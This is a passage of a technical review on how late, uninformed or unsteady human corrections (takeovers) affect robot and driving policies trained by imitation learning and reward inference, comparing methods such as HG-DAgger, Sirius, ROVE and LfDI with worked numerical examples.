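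A later analysis supports the idea that people judge a stretch of behaviour, but it is less clear that they judge progress. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 corrections by 120 people to train a model that predicts when someone will step in. The model did better with seven features of the arm's motion than with a single measure of the motion's efficiency. However, its predictions mostly improved when the researchers removed distance to the goal, the most obvious sign of progress. They infer that people pay more attention to whether the arm moves as they expect. The arm in this study followed a smooth, planned path, often to the wrong place, so people had few chances to see it stall.

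Many of these people stepped in only when the arm had nearly finished its movement. If the participants in the Q-OIL study did the same, many of their corrections began close to the goal, where the suboptimality score exaggerates small losses. Waiting can also affect the trained policy. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), policies trained on corrections given after a problem occurred made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections given in anticipation of one.

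### Poor corrections without a takeover

People can give poor corrections even if they never take control, so a low score alone doesn't show that the takeover was the cause. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports an early example, in which ten students taught a robot to push one object away from a cluster. For one policy, each student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For the other, they gave 20 demonstrations and then watched 40 half-speed videos of the robot, using a mouse to show what it should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on corrections succeeded about 40% of the time.

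Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own game-controller movements with the mouse. The correlation was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. With the mouse, they could not feel or see the effect of what they entered. The videos also showed harder situations than the demonstrations did, such as backing away from the cluster, so poor labels may not explain the whole difference in success. These results are mainly evidence against asking for labels without giving people control, which is the problem HG-DAgger set out to solve.

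The robot's controls also affect how well corrections go. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) varied how far a robot moved for a given movement by its operator. When the robot moved further, the operator reached the target sooner but overshot and oscillated around it. When it moved less, corrections succeeded more often. The drivers at Stanford overshot similarly after their steering changed, but here the control setting was enough to cause the overshooting, which would presumably spoil ordinary demonstrations too.

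The same work suggests that demonstrations can look better than they deserve because people can discard failures and try again. At the default setting, the operator succeeded in only about 40% of attempts to fit a piece in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A robot's mistake is hard to reproduce, so the person has one chance to correct it. Part of any gap between demonstrations and corrections may therefore come from what people discard rather than how they behave after a takeover.

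### The first moments of a robot takeover

The best evidence of problems at the very start of a correction comes from robot hands, and much of it concerns the equipment. Operators often control these hands with a glove that tracks their fingers. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is open when they take over, the robot's fingers jump open to match. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop* and found that switching control directly to the operator often made the robot drop a tool or release the drill's trigger.

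Their alternative keeps the robot's hand where it is and adds only the movements the operator makes after the takeover. In one task, this reduced the jump by 99.8%. With direct switching, even an operator who understood the situation perfectly would have caused the same jump, so it isn't caused by poor attention or situation awareness. Li and colleagues think people also introduce faults, and they mention "panic-induced noise" in corrections, but they did not measure it.

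The training data can also include the operator's movements while trying to match the robot's pose, according to *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026). A policy trained to imitate them would learn movements that are useful only to an operator wearing a glove.

*ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG Robotics, describes a longer period of awkwardness when people take over a humanoid robot. The operator wears motion-capture equipment and a headset. The system pauses the robot until the operator has copied its pose, then hands over control. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate, pull the robot's hand back or spend time getting used to its position. The researchers call this the adaptation stage.

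This is weaker evidence for the claim about the first seconds than it sounds, because the adaptation stage is defined as ending when the operator starts to make lasting progress on the task. The actions before that point are therefore unproductive by definition. The paper does not report how long the stage lasts, or whether the same operators also hesitate at the start of an ordinary demonstration.

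One of its experiments is more informative. When training the value function, the researchers insert a large penalty to mark where failure ends and recovery begins, normally at the end of the adaptation stage. When they moved it to the moment of takeover, so that the hesitant movements counted as part of the recovery, the robot's success rate at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. That fits the idea that the first part of a correction is worse than the rest, but each rate comes from 20 attempts, so the difference of three successes could easily be chance.

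### Corrections compared with extra demonstrations

Policies usually improve more from corrections than from extra demonstrations, at least on robot arms. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested this on seven tasks for a real two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. Policies trained on 30 demonstrations per task succeeded 30.9% of the time on average. Adding ten more demonstrations per task raised the success rate to 56.0% and took about 465 seconds of recording. Adding two rounds of corrections instead, with the operator deciding when to take over, raised it to 68.6% and took about 180 seconds.

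The corrections improved the success rate about four times as much per second of human control as the extra demonstrations did. This comparison leaves out the time operators spent watching the robot and waiting for it to fail. The extra demonstrations gave better results on three of the seven tasks, though by only one or two successes in 25 attempts. Tang and Zhi kept corrections only from runs that ended in success, which would have removed some of the worst ones. Their complaint about operators is that they may end a correction too late, after the robot could have managed alone.

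Li and colleagues found a similar advantage with robot hands. They started with a policy trained on 20 hours of demonstrations and added one hour of either new demonstrations or corrections. The new demonstrations helped only a little. Policies trained on corrections did better across three long tasks, by 19% on average according to the paper. These corrections were collected with the improved interface, so the result does not show how much an hour of corrections with jumping fingers would have helped.

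These results are compatible with the Q-OIL scores. A robot that already reaches for a box correctly learns little from ten more recordings of that motion, and can learn more from one recording of somebody clumsily freeing a stuck lid. In a simulated drawer-opening task, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) kept the amount of expert data the same and varied only when the expert took over. Policies succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately, which is much like an ordinary demonstration, and 78% when the expert waited until step 80.

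*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) includes an experiment designed to make corrections and demonstrations cover more similar situations. With one method, people take over from the robot when they expect it to fail. With another, they watch it fail and then give complete new demonstrations from similar starting conditions. This comparison is fairer than one that uses ordinary demonstrations, but the new demonstrations still begin at the start of the task, so the person may never reach the position in which the robot got stuck. The best results came from a policy trained on corrections in which people adjusted the robot's movements without taking full control.

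The clearest result against corrections comes from the humanoid robot. A policy that imitated every correction did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it was often hesitant. The two-armed robot may have fared better because of how its operators took over. They used a pair of control arms that had been mirroring the robot all along, so they could start correcting it without first getting into position.

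## How do late, uninformed and unsteady corrections mislead a learner?

The harm a poor correction does depends on what is wrong with it and how the learning method uses it. Unsteady corrections can teach a policy to overshoot, late ones leave gaps in what it learns, and uninformed ones can make a learner misjudge what people want.

### Unsteady control

Many imitation methods train a policy to minimise the squared difference between its action and the recorded one. If people took different actions in the same state, the policy learns to output their average, because the average minimises the total squared difference.

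Suppose that settled drivers make only random errors around the best action a*, while unsettled drivers also share a systematic error b. If a share p of the recordings in that state comes from unsettled driving, the policy's output approaches

(1 − p)·a* + p·(a* + b) = a* + p·b

More recordings shrink the random errors but not p·b. With n recordings, the random part is typically σ/√n, where σ is the size of a typical random error, so 100 recordings reduce a 2-degree random error to about 0.2 degrees.

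The value of p depends partly on how long people keep control. Suppose driving stays unsettled for 10 seconds after a takeover, which is within the range of the simulator estimates. Those seconds make up 67% of a 15-second correction but 17% of a 60-second one. If the best steering angle is 5 degrees and unsettled drivers turn 2.5 degrees too far, a policy trained on the short corrections would steer 6.7 degrees, and one trained on the long corrections would steer 5.4 degrees. Human-gated training tends to produce short corrections because the person hands back control as soon as the car is safe.

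Longer corrections will usually help less than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that settled and unsettled driving cover the same states. The 50 settled seconds mostly show a car in the middle of its lane after the trouble has passed, while nearly all the recordings of a car pointing at a barrier may come from the first seconds after a takeover. If so, p is close to 1 in that state, and the policy steers about 7.5 degrees there however long people drive afterwards. Ordinary demonstrations don't dilute the error much either, since good drivers rarely get into that state. A neural network generalises between similar states, so settled driving in similar states may pull its output towards a*, but this isn't guaranteed.

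Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out in training, even if they average to zero over the whole correction. Suppose a driver turns too far left and then too far right. The car points at the barrier during the first error and at the far edge of the lane during the second. The policy learns a separate response to each view, so the car may weave.

Spencer and colleagues saw weaving when they used HG-DAgger to teach a one-tenth-scale car to take a right turn. The car learned to avoid collisions, but its jerkiness, a measure of how much the steering angle kept changing, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0114 when a person drove. They blame the training data, which consisted largely of jerky recoveries. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of unsteady human steering from the effect of the positions the car had to recover from. Even a perfect driver has to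 turn sharply when the car is heading for a wall, and a policy that keeps drifting towards walls will keep making sharp turns.

Averaging also fails when people respond in different but sensible ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive into it. Many newer robot policies avoid this by learning the whole range of recorded actions and picking one. Trained on unsettled data, such a policy would make the full overshoot in a share p of cases instead of a smaller one every time. It could also reproduce the random wobbles that averaging removes.

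A learned overshoot may do little damage if it leads to states that the data cover well. A car that turns 2.5 degrees too far on an open road soon ends up slightly off-centre in its lane, where thousands of ordinary recordings show what to do. The same car beside a barrier or a lorry may hit it before it can correct the error.

### Corrections that start late

A late correction can omit the most useful lesson even if every action in it is perfect. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the person takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. If it doesn't, it will veer off again and need another rescue.

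Spencer and colleagues construct a small example in which the learner never stops needing rescue. At one junction, it can turn left into a bad position or turn right and avoid it. Whenever it turns left, an expert takes over and shows the best way out. The corrections contain no action for the junction itself, so a policy that always turns left and then copies the expert perfectly has no imitation error, even though the expert has to rescue it every time.

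The example leaves out the demonstrations that usually come before the corrections. If those cover the first junction, the policy may already have learned to turn right there. Late corrections do the most harm where there are few demonstrations, or where the policy has failed to learn from them.

Lateness also causes a problem for methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval. If a system makes ten decisions a second and the person reacts 2 seconds after the first mistake, these methods count 20 bad decisions as approved. Spencer and colleagues' method tries to prevent this by marking a stretch before each takeover as bad, 15 steps in their driving experiments. If the person takes longer than that to react, the method still counts the start of the error as good driving, but a longer stretch would mark more good actions as bad.

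Zhu and colleagues observed such delays without staging them. People supervising a simulated car in heavy traffic sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

On a simulated four-lane highway, a policy trained on these interventions with the method of Spencer and colleagues, which treats the absence of a takeover as approval, crashed or left the road in every run. HG-DAgger, which ignores the periods without a takeover, failed in 85% of runs and travelled about four times as far. Zhu and colleagues think that the delays led the first method to rate risky driving too highly, which fits with its policy being the fastest. The first method didn't always do worse, though. At a roundabout it failed in 30% of runs, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger, and at an intersection the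 two did about equally well.

### What lateness does on its own

People who take over late may also be distracted or unsteady, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the delay. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a trained policy, instead of a person, supervise a simulated humanoid robot. At each step, a program measured the difference between the learner's action and the one this expert policy would have taken. The expert took over when the sum of the squared differences over a recent window passed a threshold. Raising the threshold delayed the takeover because more error had to build up first.

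The researchers then trained HG-DAgger on three sets of expert data of equal size. The ± figures are one standard deviation.

| Average delay in the data | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

The reward was 20% lower with the high-delay data than with the low-delay data, and runs ended early about three times as often. The expert policy was never distracted and did not have to get used to the controls, so these losses come from when it took over. However, the threshold also affects which errors the expert corrects. It never corrects small errors that don't add up to the higher threshold, so the high-delay data lack corrections of minor mistakes as well as early corrections of larger ones. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of delay, though it is more realistic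 because human supervisors probably overlook minor mistakes too.

Zhu and colleagues found that the harm from delay outweighed any benefit from showing the learner recoveries from more serious trouble. In the drawer-opening task described earlier, however, policies did much better when the expert waited than when it took over immediately.

These results are compatible if there is a best moment to intervene. Spencer and colleagues found one in simulation by varying how badly the car had to drive before the expert stepped in. An expert who stepped in too readily kept the car out of the states it needed to learn about, and one who waited too long gave it hardly any corrections. When the expert in the drawer task took over immediately, the policy had no chance to make mistakes, but the humanoid had already made an error before each correction, even when the delay was short. Developers therefore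 want the policy to make mistakes and the person to respond soon after each one begins.

### Choosing without the full picture

Reward inference estimates what people value from their choices. But choices also depend on beliefs, so a learner that assumes everyone knows the situation will mistake the effects of a false belief for a preference.

Suppose that a car is approaching a slow vehicle and the neighbouring lane is empty. Braking costs the driver 2 units of time and discomfort, and changing lane costs 1. If people are noisily optimal, a common model of their choices is the softmax rule:

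P(brake) = e^(−2β) / (e^(−2β) + e^(−βc))

Here c is the penalty the driver assigns to changing lane, and β is the driver's rationality. Drivers choose at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the option with the lower penalty when β is large. With β = 1 and c = 1, informed drivers brake 27% of the time.

A driver who has just taken over and has not checked the neighbouring lane may fear that it is blocked. If they see a 10% chance of a collision that would cost 50, changing lane seems to cost 1 + 5 = 6, and they brake 98% of the time. If half of the drivers are unaware in this way, the recordings show braking in about 63% of cases. A learner that knows the cost of braking and assumes that everyone has seen the empty lane then calculates

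c = 2 + ln(0.63 / 0.37) ≈ 2.5

The learner infers that people prefer braking to changing lanes, although every one of these drivers dislikes changing lanes half as much as braking. More recordings from the same mix of drivers would only make the learner assign more probability to the wrong answer. The table shows how the estimate depends on the share of unaware drivers.

| Share of drivers who are unaware | Share who brake | Inferred cost of changing lane |
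|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 34% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 63% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 98% | 6.0 |

The inferred preference reverses once about a third of the drivers are unaware. Allowing for more random error would not prevent this. Even drivers who chose by coin toss would brake only 50% of the time, so the learner can't explain braking 63% of the time as noise around a preference for changing lane.

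A planning program that uses the inferred costs can do worse than a policy that copies the drivers. The copying policy would brake 63% of the time, but the planning program would always pick the option with the lower cost, so it would brake every time, even when its own sensors showed an empty lane. It would also apply the false preference for braking on roads where nobody had ever corrected it.

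The reversal depends on the two options having similar costs. If braking cost 5 instead of 2, the same mix of drivers would lead the learner to infer a cost of about 4.5 for changing lane, which is far too high, but the learner would still rank the options correctly. It is also unclear how many real corrections come from unaware drivers, because the video-clip experiment included too few braking decisions to show how often a false belief leads people to brake.

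### False beliefs in research on reward inference

Researchers have studied this problem for over a decade, mostly without reference to takeovers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes somebody who walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A learner that assumes full knowledge would infer that this person prefers the café, but they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The paper's model allows for both possibilities by estimating preferences and beliefs together. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain similar walks, many of the answers also mentioned false beliefs. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the model then outputs the range instead of a single explanation.

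People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) suggests that behaviour which looks poor may be nearly optimal for the world as the person imagines it. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity, and a slower version of the game's physics explained their actions better than the real one. In a separate simulation, standard reward inference failed to learn the right goals from such behaviour, but succeeded when it used an estimate of what the simulated person believed.

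This closely resembles the drivers at Stanford who turned too far after their steering became more sensitive. A learner that assumed they knew how the car would respond might overestimate how far across the road they wanted to move. But Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs about the controls stay fixed, and estimate those beliefs from tasks with known goals. A driver's feel for the car changes within seconds or minutes of a takeover, so a single estimate would be wrong for part of the correction.

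A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't evaluate a cheaper package on its merits. A robot then wrongly learns that the shopper likes flashy packaging. A similar error can occur when a driver has not seen an empty lane. The paper finds that some of these mistakes do much more harm than others. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the best possible feedback for the worst and learns the opposite of what the person wants.

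### Can a learner work out what people believed?

In the lane-change example, a learner can't work out from the drivers' choices alone how many were unaware, however many recordings it has. Drivers brake 63% of the time if none are unaware and the penalty for changing lane is 2.5, if half are unaware and the penalty is 1, or if 30% are unaware and the penalty is about 1.9.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the process that turns what the person wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A driver who steers away from a barrier might want to avoid it and be good at driving, or might want to hit it and always do the opposite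 of what would achieve that. Both accounts predict the same steering, so watching the driver for longer won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. The backwards driver is almost as simple to describe as the competent one, since the description only requires reversing both the goal and the planner. Other useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the driver wants nothing and just happens to act this way. To rule these out, a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan that it can't get from behaviour.

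Developers have plenty of such assumptions, so the proof is less discouraging than it sounds. They can assume, for example, that the driver on Highway 101 did not want to hit the wedge. They could also assume that people who have watched the traffic for 20 seconds usually choose what they want, and compare their choices with those of people who have just taken over. This second assumption is sensible, but it has to come from a source outside the log, such as the experiments on situation awareness.

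The problem is still open. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) objects that research on imperfect demonstrators usually assumes that their errors are temporary and that more data will correct them. It asks whether anyone can identify a person's bias from their behaviour at all.

### How large can the errors get?

No model of people will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads the learner to infer slightly wrong preferences or absurd ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. In the worst case, a person whose behaviour differs very little from the learner's model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. This requires the person to be biased on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data set, which is unlikely in practice.

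Their more hopeful result assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that people don't start to avoid an option as it becomes more rewarding. If this holds, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between how people act and how the model predicts they act, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error. When people have false beliefs about what their actions will do, the size of the false belief limits the difference between actual and predicted behavior.

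Hong and colleagues also tested this with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, from which the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The players didn't compensate enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's assumed model of the players more realistic, the error in the inferred location shrank steadily.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and for not establishing when log-concavity holds. They look for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, and find that the standard models can't provide one. If a person's beliefs about how actions change the world differ even slightly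 from the learner's, then for some reward functions the learner will infer a reward that is almost unrelated to the true one.

One reason is that very different preferences can produce nearly the same behaviour. In the lane-change example, drivers brake 49.8% of the time if changing lane costs 1.99 and 50.2% if it costs 2.01. The preference has reversed, but a tiny error in the model of the drivers would hide the difference. The confusion hardly matters here because the costs are almost equal. It matters more when a reward function has many parts and a planner uses it in a new environment, where a part that barely affected the recorded choices may become important.

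The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average under favourable conditions, while Skalse and Abate describe what can be guaranteed without those conditions. The lane-change learner estimates only one number, and its error grows gradually with the share of unaware drivers. A system that infers a whole reward function from camera images can go wrong in far more ways. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is not excluded.

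In both analyses, random error misleads a learner much less than false beliefs do. A learner that misjudges how random people are, by using the wrong β, will still rank behaviours correctly if the rest of its model is right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on the harm from this mistake. The limit grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times lower for a mismatch of 10% than for one of 50%. But the learner has to allow for some randomness. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a learner that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any departure from its model.

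This means that unsteady steering during a correction is a small problem for reward inference, while failing to check a mirror can be a large one. A developer who trains a system to copy actions therefore has more reason to worry about the weaving studied in simulators, and one who infers preferences has more reason to worry about gaps in the driver's situation awareness.

### People who get better as they go

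A person who has just taken over usually improves during the correction, and a learner could try to use this. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning to get it. They first assume only that the person's average shortfall per step, compared with the best fixed way of acting, shrinks towards zero over time.

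Under this assumption, the learner can find the best action in each situation simply by treating the person's most recent action there as the right one. Its total error is at most slightly larger than the person's. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better one action is than another. For that guarantee, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need the stronger assumption that people follow the softmax rule and that their reward estimates become accurate over time.

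Takeovers fit this theory poorly in one respect. A driver may settle after 10 seconds, but the next takeover puts them in a new situation, often after they have looked away again. If every correction starts with 10 poor seconds and ends soon afterwards, the average shortfall never approaches zero, however many corrections the driver gives, and the guarantee would be of little use. It would be more useful for a driver who keeps control for several minutes, although most of that time would show ordinary driving rather than the situation the system got wrong.

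### Why poor corrections can still help

Corrections can be useful despite these flaws. In the experiment with the small car, HG-DAgger learned to take the corner without collisions from 223 recorded steps of human control, whereas behavioural cloning still failed after 1,680 steps of ordinary demonstration.

The averaging formula implies that corrections improve the policy's action in a state if the error they introduce, p·b, is smaller than the error the policy would make without them. A policy with no training data from close to a wall might steer 20 degrees the wrong way, so learning to turn 2.5 degrees too far is a large improvement. As the policy gets better, the same corrections become less valuable and can start to do harm. This could explain why corrections seem so helpful in early training even when people give them badly. Developers also have reason to be more careful when correcting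 a system that already works well.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational one, as long as the learner knows the bias. In one of their simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible preferences, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preference. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while other short-sighted drivers merged, so their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the preference.

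The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its exact strength. All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the researchers knew each one's bias.

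In the lane-change example, a learner could also recover the true cost of 1 if it knew which drivers had not checked the lane and how much this added to the cost they perceived. But unaware drivers brake nearly every time, whether the true cost of changing lanes is 1 or 2, so each of their decisions carries only about a tenth as much information about that cost as an informed driver's decision. The learner would need many more recordings to get an equally precise estimate.

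Haste may reveal more about people's priorities when it forces them to choose between things they care about. A driver with plenty of time can avoid both a pothole and a cyclist, so a learner can't tell which matters more to the driver. A driver with half a second may have to hit the pothole to avoid the cyclist, which shows that the cyclist matters more. But the learner has to know that the driver saw both, or it may conclude that the driver doesn't mind potholes.

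## Can the learning method allow for poor corrections?

Learning methods can allow for some poor corrections, but none of the main ones deals with late reactions, lack of situational awareness and unsteady control together. The flaws a method can allow for depend on its assumption about what a takeover means. The oldest assumption is that the person is showing the machine what to do, so their actions deserve extra weight.

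### Giving corrections extra weight

Corrections usually make up a small share of a log, so a policy that learns equally from every recorded action learns mostly from routine work. Intervention Weighted Regression (Mandlekar et al., 2020) samples the log so that about half of the training data comes from corrections. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany et al., 2023) refines this idea in a system called Sirius, which also ignores the moments before a takeover.

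Sirius sorts recorded actions into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover, and its other actions. The 15 actions last about 2 seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. Every action in class c then gets the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the log and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Corrections get half of the training data, the 15 actions before a takeover get none, demonstrations keep their share, and the robot's other actions fill the rest. Suppose these classes make up 10%, 5%, 20% and 65% of a log. An action from a correction then counts five times, an action from a demonstration once, and an ordinary robot action about 0.46 times.

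This method partly allows for a late takeover, because the policy does not copy what the robot did while the operator was reacting. But it does not allow for the operator's own first seconds of control, which count five times as much as a demonstration. Suppose the data for one state contains 40 actions from settled demonstrations and 10 from unsettled corrections that turn the wheel 2.5 degrees too far. The policy would turn the wheel 0.5 degrees too far if every action had equal weight, but 1.4 degrees too far if the corrections counted five times as much.

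Sirius still did better than the older method, by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real robot-arm tasks. Its policies got worse when Liu and colleagues raised or lowered the corrections' share from one half, and when they treated the 15 actions before a takeover like any other robot actions. The corrections must have been useful overall. In one simulated task, the researchers kept only the 15% or so of recorded runs with the most interventions, and the policy did at least as well. But each task had only one operator, so the 2-second window may not suit slower operators.

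A more recent comparison suggests that corrections don't need extra weight. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) collected four rounds of corrections with each of four methods. The table shows how often the final policies succeeded in two simulated tasks.

| Method | Moving strawberries | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (demonstrations and corrections only) | 92.8% | 90.0% |
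| Sirius weighting | 78.8% | 71.6% |
| Copying everything, including the robot's actions | 10.8% | 88.0% |
| Learning adjustments to a fixed policy | 46.8% | 19.6% |

In these simulations, a person chose when to take over, but a motion-planning program made the corrective movements. The first seconds of each correction were therefore as good as the rest, so the results can't show which method works best when the first seconds are worse.

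People made the corrections in six tasks on real robots. Policies trained with HG-DAgger on 100 runs with corrections succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts, compared with 48% to 80% for policies trained on 100 extra demonstrations instead. Ai and colleagues did not trim the corrections or give their first seconds less weight. This is good evidence that a policy trained on whole corrections can still be excellent. The result may depend on the equipment, because the operators held control arms that had been following the robot's movements, which probably spared them much of the usual fumbling. The experiment also did not test whether trimmed corrections would have worked better still.

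### Judging the person's actions as well

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 uses positive and negative labels instead of weights, so its policy can learn from mistakes that Sirius would discard. But the company labels every human correction as positive, so the policy learns from poor corrections as if they were good, just as it does in HG-DAgger.

*ROVE*, the method from XPENG Robotics for humanoid robots, does not assume that people are right. It scores the robot's and the operator's actions alike, in groups of 16 steps. If V is minus the number of steps that the robot still needs to finish, the score of a group is

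A = V(afterwards) − V(before) − 16

An operator who spends 16 steps pulling the robot's hand back and getting used to its position leaves V unchanged and scores −16. An operator who uses those 16 steps to bring the robot 20 steps closer to finishing scores 4. The method labels the highest-scoring 30% of groups positive and the rest negative. When the robot is working, the system steers the policy towards behaviour labelled positive.

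For this to work, the value function needs to set a high standard. Suppose that half of the recorded recoveries from some position take 40 steps and the other half take 100. If the value function predicted the average, 70 steps, a mediocre 60-step recovery would look good. ROVE therefore penalises the value function more for predicting too many steps than for predicting too few. If the penalty for predicting too many were nine times as large, the estimate would be 46 steps, and the 60-step recovery would count as slow.

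Over three rounds of training, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. On average, ROVE did better than both HG-DAgger and a version of the π*0.6 method that marked corrections as positive once the operator had adapted. ROVE also trained its value function differently from that version, so the comparison doesn't show how much judging the operator's actions helped.

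The approach depends on a value function that assigns low values to bad actions. Counting the remaining steps works for tasks involving bread and toasters, where a fumble adds time. It would work less well for steering, since a car that weaves along a motorway arrives at almost the same time as one that doesn't.

### Learning from what came before the takeover

A takeover is also evidence that the system was doing badly. A method that uses this evidence can train the system to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, even when the person's corrections are poor.

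Expert Intervention Learning does this with a cost function Q, which assigns a cost to each action a in each state s. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, set three constraints on it:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for what the robot did well before a takeover, where B is a fixed threshold;
- Q(s, a) > B for what it did just before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every action a that the person took and every alternative a′.

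The policy then chooses the action with the lowest cost. Also applying the second constraint to the start of the correction is a sensible way to handle a late takeover, but it doesn't help with unsteady control, because the third constraint still ranks an overshoot above the correct steering angle. Spencer and colleagues did not use this option in their experiments because their expert recovered quickly.

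Their small car drove more smoothly than it did with HG-DAgger. Its jerkiness fell to 0.0135, about four-fifths of the way from HG-DAgger's level to a person's. This was probably because it also learned from the smooth stretches in which nobody intervened, so jerky recoveries made up less of its training data. It needed 311 steps of human control to learn the turn, instead of 223.

The method relies on a consistent expert who takes over promptly, which probably explains why it did so badly with late takeovers on the simulated highway.

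RLIF, a method by Luo and others, does not need the person's actions to be good examples. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, it gives the system a negative reward for the states just before a takeover and uses reinforcement learning to find better actions. Unsteady corrections should therefore do little harm, but the robot has to discover good actions largely through practice. When four people supervised a simulated robot arm, RLIF failed to learn two tasks within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps allowed. RLIF can also penalize the wrong states if the person takes over late, because the penalty falls just before the takeover even if the mistake came much earlier.

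### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) for supervisors who are sometimes slow. It has four steps:

1. The person rates each takeover afterwards on a four-level scale. Level 1 means that the system had made only a minor mistake, and level 2 a serious one, such as a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps. At level 3, failure was certain without an immediate takeover. At level 4, the takeover came too late.
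2. A program compares pairs of driving segments of equal length. One segment in each pair ended in a takeover and the other did not. If the first has the same level as the second or a higher one, the program assumes that it was worse.
3. From these comparisons, the system learns a cost for every action in every state. If the costs in two segments add up to C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that the first is worse is e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂). With totals of 3 and 1, this is 88%.
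4. A new policy learns to imitate the person wherever the person was in control, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including in states where it has no human action to copy.

The rule in step 2 makes sense because the level shows how much bad driving the person tolerated. If a tolerant supervisor took over during one segment and a stricter supervisor did not take over during another, the first segment was probably worse.

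Comparing whole segments also avoids having to decide which of the 30 or so steps before a takeover were bad. Harmless actions occur in segments without a takeover too, so the method tends to assign them a low cost, while actions that mostly occur before takeovers get a higher one.

On the simulated highway, LfDI had far fewer failures than the older methods. The table also shows the results when Zhu and colleagues changed parts of LfDI.

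| Method | Runs that ended in failure |
|---|---|
| LfDI with several cost functions instead of one | 28% |
| LfDI | 34% |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 50% |
| LfDI with noisy labels | 58% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% |
| LfDI without training on altered human actions | 99% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% |

To make the noisy labels, the researchers replaced the person's rating with the level of delay they had asked the person to aim for. The failure rate rose by 24 percentage points, but even these noisy labels were much better than none.

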